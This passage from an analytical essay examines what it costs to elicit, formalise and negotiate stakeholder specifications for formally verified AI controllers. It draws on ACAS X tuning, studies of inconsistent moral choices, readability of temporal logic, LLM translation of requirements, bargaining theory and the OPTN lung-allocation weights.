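Intuition about priorities was unreliable too. In a small test, Lepird gave 99 per cent of the weight to avoiding near-collisions and 1 per cent to avoiding alerts, which sounds responsible. The search then concentrated on safety and paid too little attention to nuisance alerts. After an expert had compared some of the resulting policies, the fitted weights were 51 and 49 per cent. (This doesn't make an alert as bad as a near-collision, since each weight applies to how well a policy meets a target rate.)

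For the full system, the team tuned eight penalties and measured twelve aspects of performance. They set the first weights by intuition, ran the search for several weeks, and took five of the best policies to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. Comparing the five policies was a small task because they form only ten pairs.

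The fitted weights moved in the direction of the experts' written comments, which said that the first two measures were better than necessary and that the twelfth needed work. The combined weight of the first two fell from 30 per cent to 15, while the weight of the twelfth rose from 5 per cent to 23. After a second search, all three measures that the experts wanted to improve had improved by 3 to 8 per cent, and the first two had barely changed. Lepird warns that some improvement would have come anyway, because the second search started where the first had stopped.

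He leaves out the names of the twelve measures to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities "on public trial". If households are to vote on a grid specification, its measures couldn't be withheld in this way. He does not list passengers among the groups consulted. The consultation was quick partly because everyone in it knew the subject and already had a place in the industry.

The whole project took nine years to produce a standard and thirteen to gain worldwide recognition. The Federal Aviation Administration began formal research in 2009. American and European standards bodies finalised the joint standard in September 2018, and the International Civil Aviation Organization added it to its own standards in November 2022, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that tuning took 15 months, during which engineers alternated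 between simulating the system and adjusting it. Asking experts to compare policies can account for only a small part of this time. Aviation is also slow when no preferences are being elicited, and an earlier minor revision of TCAS took nearly six years.

The ACAS X experts could express a complicated trade-off in a handful of comparisons, so elicitation can take few working hours. But each round of comparisons had to wait for weeks of computation, because people needed real policies to compare, and the team repeated the cycle several times. In a deployment with the same structure, stakeholders would spend much more time waiting for the next round than answering questions.

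### People change their answers

Lepird's method allows for inconsistent answers, and Boerstler and colleagues measured how common they are. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked each person to make 60 choices between kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least half of the answers. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the order shuffled so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition.

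When the choice was easy, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. When it was controversial, Boerstler and colleagues reported that people changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time across the two studies. In the larger study, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time, and only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

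Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because in the controversial cases of the larger study, changed answers took longer than consistent ones. People changed their answers mostly when the weights fitted to their own choices rated the two patients nearly equal. This is a problem for adaptive elicitation, which tends to ask about close calls because predictable answers provide no information. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that the benefit of adaptive questions depends on how much people's answers vary and on whether the assumed formula fits how they think.

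The instability also affects the fitted formula. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different days agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and models of two different people agreed about 74 per cent of the time. One person's models therefore differed between days almost as much as the models of different people differed from each other, but the comparison is a little unfair because the latter were fitted to more data, from all of each person's sessions.

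Part of the disagreement also comes from fitting each model to so few answers. The researchers simulated a person who always followed fixed rules, and the models fitted to that person's separate sessions still agreed only 88 or 89 per cent of the time. Model fitting therefore accounts for more than half of the 20 percentage points of disagreement within a real person, and the person's own inconsistency accounts for the other seven to nine.

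One remedy is to ask each question on three different days and take the majority answer, which requires three times as many answers. If a person departs from their usual view 14 per cent of the time, independently each time, the majority answer will differ from that view about 5 per cent of the time.

| Method, for 10 criteria and 20 people | Answers | At 10 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
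| Adaptive, 27 questions per person | 540 | 1.5 hours | 18 hours |
| Every pair of criteria | 900 | 2.5 hours | 30 hours |
| Adaptive, on three days | 1,620 | 4.5 hours | 54 hours |
| Every pair, on three days | 2,700 | 7.5 hours | 90 hours |

Even 90 hours is four and a half hours per person, about as much as the food charity's participants gave. At £50 an hour it would cost £4,500, a small fraction of the price of an average citizens' jury. The repeats add a week or two of elapsed time, since three rounds in one afternoon would not show whether people change their minds overnight. Repetition can't settle which answer to use when a person is torn, but a specification can often avoid relying on that answer, because someone who sees two policies as nearly equal loses little whichever one is chosen.

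### From weights to limits

Under a weighted sum, enough cheap electricity can compensate for any harm, including a hospital without power. Most people want to rule out some outcomes whatever the benefits, which requires limits. European researchers assessed ACAS X against such limits. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes safety and operational indicators in two tiers of importance, each with a rationale and a proposed threshold of acceptability.

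Choosing thresholds is difficult at the start of a project because, as Lepird points out, designers often don't yet know which ones would be appropriate. If a threshold is too strict, the search for a proof fails because no controller can meet it, while one that is too loose protects nobody. A sensible approach is to first use the value function to find the policies that stakeholders like best, then set each threshold a little below what those policies achieve on that criterion. This requires an extra round with the stakeholders, who have to see the achievable figures before they can agree on thresholds.

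Engineers usually write the limits in *temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". A limit for hospitals might look like this:

P≥0.9999 [ G ( hospital_off → F≤10 hospital_on ) ]

The formula requires that, with a probability of at least 99.99 per cent, every hospital that loses mains power gets it back within ten minutes. It is short, but writing it means deciding whether a clinic is a hospital, whether a half-second flicker counts as "off", and what period the probability applies to. The period matters because a one in ten thousand chance of failure per day adds up to about 3.6 per cent per year. These decisions are about definitions rather than preferences, so an elicitation that covers only trade-offs will miss them, and an engineer will make them instead.

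Stakeholders who sign the specification need to notice when the engineer has filled in parts of it wrongly. This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will have to trust only the specification and the assumptions around it, which they must "understand and audit carefully".

### Whether people can tell what a specification permits

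Researchers often recommend formal specifications because humans can supposedly read them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found none that had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors. It then tested the claim with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

The setting was a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 specifications for the blue team, 17 to 49 symbols long, and had to say whether each one was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), was impossible to satisfy, or permitted plans in which blue lost. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

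Participants usually recognised a good specification, but when a specification permitted a loss, they missed it more than half the time, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found one winning plan, although the question was about all the plans. Participants preferred the formula written out in English but were not measurably more accurate with it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better but were just as confident when they were wrong.

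The game was new to all the participants, who earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer and had no software to help them. A grid engineer with a month and a good simulator should do much better. But training alone did little in the follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). Participants averaged 65 per cent, and a standard teaching method based on active practice made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

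Specialists also have trouble writing formal specifications. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas for dangerous situations on the road. The logicians who wrote the formulas used a debugging tool that shows what a formula means through examples. They had expected it to help beginners, but they needed it themselves to make their first attempts match what they meant.

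So a household representative's signature on a page of formulas, or on an English paraphrase of them, is weak evidence that the household agrees with what the formulas permit. Either each stakeholder group pays for its own trained checker, which adds to the direct cost, or the team has to find something other than formulas for people to check.

### Language models as translators

Until recently, a specialist had to write every formula by hand, after repeated conversations with the people who knew what it should mean. Language models now write a good first draft. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from seven real software documents, had six models translate each one five times, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per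 cent for GPT 5.2.

With five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements. This helps only if somebody can recognise the correct one, and Newcomb and Ochoa note that this takes some knowledge of temporal logic. Two translations of the same requirement by GPT 5.2 had the same structure only 37 per cent of the time. Often the model had just written the same thing in different ways, so a reviewer can't treat a difference between drafts as a sign of error.

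The most common fault, found in 32 cases, was leaving a phrase of the requirement out of the formula. In another 23, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions. Models often wrote only that override is allowed when neither condition holds, which looks right but does not forbid override when either does. Only 17 per cent of first attempts got this requirement right. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and others may only listen. Models tended to cover the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27 per cent of first attempts were correct.

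The models did well when a sentence had a clear trigger and response, and badly when it dealt with permissions, exceptions and different roles. Long requirements were not especially hard. The trouble with permissions, exceptions and roles is a problem for stakeholder specifications, because much of the negotiation is about who may do what and when a rule doesn't apply. For example, "Disconnect the northern district first, unless a hospital there is on backup power" is the difficult kind of requirement because it contains an exception.

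The six models date from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger, so a team starting today would probably see lower error rates. But a specification is correct only if all its formulas are. If each requirement independently has an 83 per cent chance of being translated correctly, a set of 20 will be entirely correct about 2 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, a set of 100 will be entirely correct about 37 per cent of the time. Someone still has to review every formula, because nothing shows which ones are wrong.

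There are few measurements of how long this review takes. If two reviewers spend 15 minutes each on every formula, 100 requirements take 50 hours, a little over a week of work for one person. That would be little work compared with writing the formulas from scratch or holding a citizens' assembly. But the reviewers would have to read formulas, which Siu's participants did badly.

Software can do part of the checking. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes two automatic tests. A specification should accept examples of correct behaviour, and it should reject the same examples after they have been altered to be wrong. In one case, expert reviewers had rated as "strong" an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, but an automatic test showed that an empty result would always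 pass. A grid specification could have the same flaw. For example, a controller could satisfy "No district loses power before a district of lower priority" by disconnecting every district at once.

These tests start from correct examples, which only the stakeholders can supply. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

### Checking cases instead of formulas

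People may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, a tool that takes a request in plain English, generates several candidate programs, and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. The user then sees one such case at a time and says whether the result is right. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with the tool, compared with 40 per cent without it. The study was small and the users were programmers, but it is the most encouraging evidence so far that checking a few well-chosen cases can replace a close reading.

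Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply the same idea to temporal logic. Their software lists every formula up to a given size that fits the user's answers so far. There can be millions. It picks two, constructs a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula and often many. For a delivery robot, the user might reject "pick up, pick up, deliver", which shows that the robot must deliver one object before it collects the next.

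Across 36 target formulas, the software needed about six questions on top of ten initial examples. When it was limited to sequences possible in a particular environment, it needed two or three. The user never sees a formula, and can add hints in plain English that reduce the number of questions by up to 16 per cent.

But the user in these experiments was a program that always labelled the examples correctly. The software deletes every formula that conflicts with an answer, so a single wrong answer deletes the correct formula. Judging roughly from the kidney studies, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 answers is 15 per cent if people err on 1 per cent of the examples, and 89 per cent if they err on 13 per cent, as in the controversial cases. A version for real stakeholders would have to treat answers as evidence that may be wrong, as Lepird's method does, and ask more questions.

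The number of answers also grows with the length of the specification. A hundred requirements with 16 answers each would take a stakeholder about 13 hours at 30 seconds per answer, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. davidad's plan to record where stakeholders defer to one another would help. If each requirement went only to the four stakeholders out of 20 who know or care most about it, the average would fall to less than three hours. The households would then rely on the operator to check the rules for reserve power, and the operator would rely on the households to check what counts as fair warning before a power cut.

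## Bargaining over trade-offs and risk limits

Elicitation gives the team a value function for each stakeholder, and the functions will conflict. A household may gladly pay £30 a year to avoid an hour of blackout that barely affects a factory with its own generator, and more questions won't change that. Somebody still has to choose one policy for everyone. davidad's architecture leaves this choice to the bargaining solver, a program that works in three steps:

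1. Score every candidate policy for every stakeholder, using the value functions.
2. Discard every *dominated* policy, which leaves only the Pareto-optimal ones.
3. Apply a bargaining rule to the policies that remain, and pick one.

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. A stakeholder's gain from a policy is its value to them, *u*, minus their disagreement value, *d*, which is what they would get without a deal. Nash's rule picks the policy with the largest product of gains:

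(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

The rule chooses only among *acceptable* policies, which leave nobody below their disagreement value. If one stakeholder gains nothing, the product of the gains is zero, so the rule avoids policies that ignore somebody. Stakeholders' scores also don't need a common unit. If the households' scores all became ten times larger, every product would grow tenfold and the choice would stay the same.

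Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. It selects a policy that gives every stakeholder the same fraction of the largest gain they could get from any acceptable policy. A short list may contain no such policy, in which case the natural substitute is the one that gives the worst-off stakeholder, measured by this fraction, the highest fraction.

### An example with three policies

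Suppose a grid operator and a representative of the households must choose among three policies, and each side gets 2 if the talks fail.

| Policy | Value to operator | Value to households | Product of gains | Product if households claim a disagreement value of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 × 0 = 0 | not acceptable |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

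No policy dominates another. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rules both select B. Under B, the operator gets 63 per cent of its largest possible gain and the households get 67 per cent of theirs, whereas C would give the operator only 25 per cent.

Now suppose the households claim that they would get 5 without a deal. Nash's rule switches to C, which gives them 8 instead of 6 and the operator 3 less. Any claim between about 4.7 and 8 has this effect. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also switches to C, but only because A is no longer acceptable and so no longer counts towards the operator's largest gain. If the analyst still counted A, the rule would stay with B, so the outcome can depend on a detail of the definition that hardly any stakeholder will read.

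davidad's sketch allows lotteries between policies, which soften the effect of the lie. Nash's rule would then choose C with a probability of 7/12 and B otherwise, so the households would expect 7.2 instead of 8. But if the operator also exaggerates, and claims it would get 8 without a deal, no policy is acceptable to both sides. The talks fail, even though B would have left both of them much better off.

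Unequal weights can change the choice, just as a false claim can. The solver applies them by raising each stakeholder's gain to the power of their weight before multiplying the gains together. With honest disagreement values, the choice moves from B to C once the households hold more than about 69 per cent of the total weight.

With 20 stakeholders and 10,000 candidate policies, a laptop can do the bargaining calculation on all 200,000 values in a few seconds. Simulating the policies to obtain those values can take a lot of computation, as it did for ACAS X, but engineers would have to do much of that anyway. For stakeholders, most of the effort goes into agreeing on the inputs, above all the weights and the disagreement values.

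### What happens without a deal

For a grid, the obvious disagreement point is keeping the present controller running. This makes exaggeration harder, because records show how often each district lost power and what people paid. They don't show how much people minded, so part of the disagreement value remains private. The status quo also favours whoever already does well under it. A district that almost never loses power has a high disagreement value, which the solver will protect.

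If a team ignores disagreement points and maximises total benefit, some stakeholders may have good reason to refuse. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) studies this problem in a mathematical model of regions that share donated organs. Pooling the waiting lists reduces waste, because an organ with no suitable patient nearby can go to a patient elsewhere. But if regions differ in supply and demand, a policy that treats every patient equally can take so many organs from high-supply regions that those regions would do better alone.

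Okada addresses this by adjusting the priorities so that each region keeps enough of the benefit to stay in. His algorithm finds a policy close to the best possible total while limiting what any region loses by joining to an arbitrarily small amount. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so computation is again not the obstacle. Using such a method in a real negotiation still requires credible figures for how each region would do on its own.

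### Which compromises people endorse

Stakeholders also have to agree on the rule for choosing a compromise. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer to maximize the product of everyone's benefits, as Nash proposed, or the sum. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals and picked the best compromise. The proposals affected three groups of equal size, for example by making medical visits cheaper or adding years of life.

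In one scenario, the first proposal saved two groups $101 a visit and the third group $1, while the second saved every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). Where the sum and product favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The four conditions had 102 participants each and differed only in the charts that accompanied the text.

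The participants were online workers who judged other people's gains and had nothing at stake. The experiment is therefore evidence that bystanders find Nash's rule fair, which would help a regulator defend it in public. It is weaker evidence that the people who lose would accept the result. The scenarios also gave every group the same disagreement value, so they don't test the input that is easiest to manipulate.

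The choice of rule may matter less often than the theoretical debate suggests. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios at random, the sum and the product picked different proposals only about 17 per cent of the time. The share would probably be higher with thousands of policies to choose from, but many of the differences would then be small. A team could run several rules, then use meeting time to choose between them only if the results differ enough for stakeholders to care.

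If the results differ, stakeholders could negotiate over a single number. Moore and colleagues describe a formula with a setting, α, that controls how strongly it opposes inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1 gives Nash's product, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-off group counts.

### Private information and delay

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent some worthwhile deals. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. Either may walk away, no outsider adds money, and the possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. No procedure can then guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place, because each side has an incentive to misstate its value.

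The loss can be moderate. In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best procedure completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. This misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but they are the least valuable ones, so it loses only about 16 per cent of the total benefit.

Several of these assumptions don't hold in a grid negotiation, which mostly helps. A regulator can impose a decision, so some parties can't walk away. Public money can compensate a group that would otherwise lose. And if everyone knows that the controller will save £120 million a year, they all agree that a deal is worthwhile and argue only about how to share the savings.

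George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when many people with private values must all consent to a shared project, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows. A team that adds stakeholders to make a deployment more legitimate should therefore be cautious about giving each of them a veto.

Private information also causes delay. Without it, bargaining theory predicts hardly any. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a benefit that shrinks while they argue. If each side knows how much delay costs the other, the first offer is one that the other side accepts at once. The first proposer's share is

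(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of the benefit's value that each side retains after one round of delay. If a round costs each side 1 per cent, the first proposer gets just over half. If it costs the first proposer 1 per cent and the other side 5 per cent, the first proposer gets 84 per cent.

When the two sides are equally patient and offers follow each other very quickly, the result approaches Nash's solution. This is a good argument for using a solver, which can reach the same outcome without months of bargaining. But hard bargaining favours whoever can wait longest. An operator with a working controller can wait for years, while a start-up paying idle engineers can't, and someone who relies on a ventilator has the most to lose from another winter of blackouts. If the solver's weights reflect these differences in bargaining power, its result will be unfair in the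 same way.

Things change when one side can't tell how strong the other's position is. A party that does fairly well without a deal loses less by waiting, so it can prove its strength by holding out. Return to the households that claim a disagreement value of 5. Suppose the values in the table are per year and the deployment ends on a fixed date five years from now. Accepting B today would give the households 30 in total. If they hold out for *t* years and then get C, they end up with:

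- 40 − 6*t* if their true disagreement value is 2
- 40 − 3*t* if it is 5

After 20 months, households with a value of 2 would have done just as well by accepting B at the start. Only households with a value of 5 have a reason to wait longer, so about 20 months of waiting makes the claim believable. But the honest households lose 5 compared with getting C immediately, and the operator goes 20 months without the benefits of a deal. An independent audit of what the households would get without a deal might settle the question in weeks, so it is probably one of the better uses of a team's money.

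These models leave out some ordinary sources of delay. Real representatives have to consult their members, get legal advice and find a date when everyone can meet. A change to the world model may also reopen a nearly complete bargain.

### Choosing the limits directly

The stakeholders could instead negotiate the limits directly, without putting a value on every policy. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI systems in general. Each stakeholder states the minimum requirements a system must meet for them to consent to its use. Before development begins, the group combines these requirements into a short list of measures, each with a binding threshold.

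To choose the measures, they suggest *multi-winner voting*, which selects several options at once and can ensure that a sizeable minority gets some of its choices. To choose each threshold, they suggest a rule based on the median. Suppose five stakeholders want to limit blackouts to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6 hours a year. The median is 2 hours and the mean is 2.7. If the last stakeholder exaggerates by asking for 20 hours, the mean rises to 5.5 but the median stays at 2. This is an important advantage over Nash's rule, which rewarded the households for a false claim.

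Using the median is also a problem when a stakeholder's consent depends on the threshold. Two of the five stakeholders asked for less than 2 hours, so the group has adopted a limit they called unacceptable. Using the strictest proposal would satisfy everyone, but it would also give each stakeholder a veto and encourage them to exaggerate.

Taking the median for each measure separately can also produce a set of limits that no controller can meet. Suppose a controller can meet strict limits on any two of blackouts, bills and emissions, but not on all three. One stakeholder wants strict limits on blackouts and bills, another on blackouts and emissions, and a third on bills and emissions. Each request is achievable, but two of the three stakeholders want a strict limit on each measure, so all three medians are strict and no controller can meet them all. The team would learn this only when the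 search for a proof failed. Bachmann and colleagues say that choosing measures and thresholds together is an open problem, and they know of no earlier work on it.

*Policy aggregation* avoids impossible combinations by having stakeholders rank whole policies, which are achievable by construction. In a 2024 paper of that name, Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person would find worse. The households might prefer a policy to 90 per cent of the alternatives, and the operator might prefer it to 70 per cent. These percentages don't depend on how either side scales its values, and they allow the use of several ordinary voting methods, including the Borda count. The team could then take the limits from the winning policy. But stakeholders can still misstate their preferences, and somebody still has to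 simulate the policies.

*AI of the People* claims that each use of an AI system needs its own authorisation, because stakeholders' preferences can vary greatly between uses. This may be the paper's most consequential claim for the total cost of verified AI. Bachmann and colleagues assume for now that each authorisation is completely independent. If they are right, the stakeholders of a second grid would have to negotiate from the beginning, even if it used the same software.

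They also want stakeholders to have a say in the training data, the labels, the type of model, the training objectives and the deployed system's behaviour. Negotiating each of these separately would multiply the cost. Verified AI could make much of this negotiation unnecessary. If a proof guarantees that the controller keeps blackouts below the agreed limit, households have less reason to care which data trained it. They would still have a stake in matters the specification leaves out, such as where the data came from.

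### Negotiating software requirements

Requirements engineers have negotiated for decades without a solver. In the WinWin method, which Barry Boehm and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed in the 1990s, each stakeholder lists their "win conditions", the results they need to count the project as a success. When win conditions conflict, participants record an "issue", propose options for resolving it, and turn the option they accept into an agreement.

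EasyWinWin, a later version by Boehm, Paul Grünbacher and Robert Briggs, turns this into a facilitated workshop that takes days rather than months. Participants brainstorm, agree on a glossary, and vote on how important and how difficult each win condition is. If the votes on a condition vary widely, the facilitator asks people to explain their votes, which often reveals a misunderstanding or a fact that only one person knew.

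Boehm and Alexander Egyed analysed the records of student teams that used WinWin to negotiate requirements for a university library's multimedia archives. They report in *Software Requirements Negotiation* (1998) that most win conditions were uncontroversial and never became part of an issue. If the same is true of a grid, the length of the talks will depend more on the number of conflicts than on the length of the specification. Suppose 30 of 100 requirements cause a conflict, and 20 people spend an hour on each conflict. The talks would fit into a week of meetings and take 600 working hours, which would cost £30,000 at £50 an hour.

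This is probably optimistic for a grid. The library and its students all wanted a working archive, and one person's search function seldom took anything away from anyone else. When two districts compete for a limited supply of power, a facilitator can clear up misunderstandings, but the conflict remains.

### A negotiated formula for donated lungs

American organ allocation is a much harder test, because every lung that goes to one patient cannot go to another. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules, supervised by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). In December 2018 the OPTN Board approved a framework called *continuous distribution* for all organs (OPTN 2019). Each patient gets a score, a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency and distance from the donor, and the organ is offered first to the patient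 with the highest score.

The old rules for allocating donor lungs sorted patients into 36 classes. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a healthier one at 249 miles because of a boundary at 250. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the several steps taken to set the new weights.

The lung committee first had researchers work out the weights implied by the old rules. For adult donors, closeness had 81 per cent of the weight, medical priority 10, blood type 5 and age 4. The committee then ran a survey of pairwise comparisons, in which 196 participants gave high priority to children, to survival before and after the transplant, and to patients whose biology makes them hard to match. Efficiency ranked low, except among respondents from the organisations that collect organs and offer them to hospitals. The old rules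 had therefore given most of the weight to something that participants generally ranked low. The participants were not a cross-section of the public, since 44 per cent worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, according to OPTN (2020).

The committee used the survey as a starting point and adjusted the weights after simulating the effects of four sets, then six more. Researchers at MIT calculated how much of one goal each change would sacrifice for another. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30 per cent would not benefit them further. The committee also changed its measure of success from one-year to five-year survival after a transplant, because some survey respondents objected that one year was too short.

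The final weights match one of the six sets in the second round of simulations, which predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list under all six. The Board considered the proposal in December 2021, after two months of public comment, and the score took effect on 9 March 2023, according to Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect*. The change took four years and three months from the Board's decision on the framework. The survey was open for only about two of those months, and 15 months passed between the Board meeting and the score taking effect.

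The early results are good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the research so far, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

### How the agreement on lungs came undone

Organisations that place donor lungs are supposed to offer them to patients in order of score, but they sometimes skip people to place a lung faster. About 15 per cent of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. In 2025 HRSA linked a rise in this skipping to the new score, which put patients from more hospitals near the top of the list. One member of the lung committee calculated that, given the response times hospitals are allowed, working through the first 20 places could take at least 11 hours.

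The Board asked the committee to consider giving more weight to efficiency. Several members questioned the need for a change, because skipping had already started to fall and simulations suggested slightly worse access for children and short patients (OPTN, 2025, minutes of 17 November). They wanted three to six more months of data. Twelve members voted to leave the weights unchanged. When asked for a second choice in case the Board insisted on a change, nine chose an efficiency weight of 15 per cent and three abstained.

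Three days later the Board adopted the second option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). The change raised the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and multiplied every other weight by 85/90 to keep the total at 100 per cent. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights before and after the change.

| Goal | Weight from 2023 | Emergency weight |
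|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 15% |

The calculation takes a minute, and the Board made its request in October and voted in November. But it acted before asking for public comment, and many of the people affected objected. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, wrote a letter of protest that 17 patient organisations signed. LifeLink of Georgia, which collects organs and shares the aim of reducing skipping, urged the Board to explain why it had departed from its own experts' advice.

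The new weights were still slow to take effect. The foundation expected them to do so on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote, and OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that they took effect. Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). The measure expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently, and the latest OPTN news on HRSA's website in November 2026 did not mention a final vote.

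In bargaining terms, the organisations that place organs had an outside option, because they could skip the list when following it became too slow. They made up only 9 per cent of the survey's participants, but cared more about efficiency than any other group. There is little evidence that the 2023 weights failed because they gave these organisations too little. Organs also go out of sequence in kidney and liver allocation, which has never used such a score, and skipping of lungs fell in late 2025 before anyone had changed the weights. Still, a team working on a grid should ask the control-room engineers early what would make them switch to manual control, because a specification that they routinely override would protect nobody, even if its proof were sound.

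### The other organs

The dispute over lungs also stopped work on the other organs. HRSA ordered a pause on new continuous distribution work from 1 July 2025, and its *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the network should first deal with organs allocated out of sequence.

| Organ | Start of work | Progress | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Framework in December 2018, concept paper in August 2019 | In use since March 2023 | Emergency weights since 2026, no final vote reported |
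| Kidney and pancreas | Concept paper in 2021 | Factors chosen, public consulted, weights simulated | Paused in July 2025 |
| Liver and intestine | December 2021 | Factors defined, analysis of weights starting in June 2025 | Paused in July 2025 |
| Heart | Framework in December 2018 | Not in use; HRSA mentioned it in August 2025 as a possible next organ | Covered by the 2025 pause |

After about four years, OPTN's kidney committee had still not put a score into use, although *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* lists faster policy changes among the benefits of a uniform system. In the July 2025 minutes, the committee's chair said that the goal had changed (OPTN, 2025). The committee had set out to convert the existing rules into a score, and was later expected to improve the whole system as well. The liver committee had only just finished defining its factors (OPTN, 2025),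 and its members worried that the pause would make them lose momentum.

In January 2026, HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) still made the end of the pause depend on fixing the problem of skipped patients. Later that year, HRSA expected most committee work to resume only after it awarded a new contract for administrative support. None of these delays came from patients and surgeons disagreeing about weights, so a better bargaining rule would not have shortened them.

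## Getting approval, and how long public procedures take

Once the stakeholders reach a bargain, someone must decide whether the controller may run. In davidad's 2022 sketch, a weighted vote would decide this, but the sketch doesn't specify how large the majority should be or where an outvoted stakeholder can appeal. These details can matter more than the weights.

Suppose the Pittsburgh food charity's stakeholders had voted in blocs on whether to launch their algorithm, using the weights they gave one another: 46 per cent for staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. If more than half of the weight is enough, the staff can win with any one other group, and the other three groups can win together without the staff. The donors, with 11 per cent, then have as much power over the result as the recipient organisations, with 24. If the threshold rises to 60 per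 cent, the staff get a veto and the donors' vote can never change the result. So a team that spends months agreeing on weights may undo much of that agreement if it chooses the threshold hastily.

### How many should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard analysis in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They add up two costs for each possible rule, where a rule says that *k* members of a group must agree:

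- The *external cost* is what a member expects to lose from decisions that others impose on them. It falls as *k* rises, and at unanimity it is zero, because everyone has a veto.
- The *decision cost* is the time and effort of getting *k* people to agree. It rises with *k*, and steeply towards the end, because somebody whose signature is the last one missing can ask a high price for it.

The best rule is the *k* with the smallest sum. Nothing in the argument favours one half over any other fraction.

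Unanimous approval can be unlikely even when each stakeholder is very likely to accept a draft. If 20 stakeholders each accept it with a probability of 0.95, independently of one another, the probability that all 20 accept is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

| Votes needed out of 20 | Chance that a draft passes | Average number of drafts | Stakeholders who can be overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 2.8 | 0 |
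| 19 | 74% | 1.4 | 1 |
| 18 | 92% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 9 |

If each new draft takes two months and has the same chance of approval as the first, requiring unanimity adds about three and a half months on average, while requiring 18 votes adds five days. With only five stakeholders, the first draft wins unanimous approval 77 per cent of the time, so a small private deployment can probably require unanimity.

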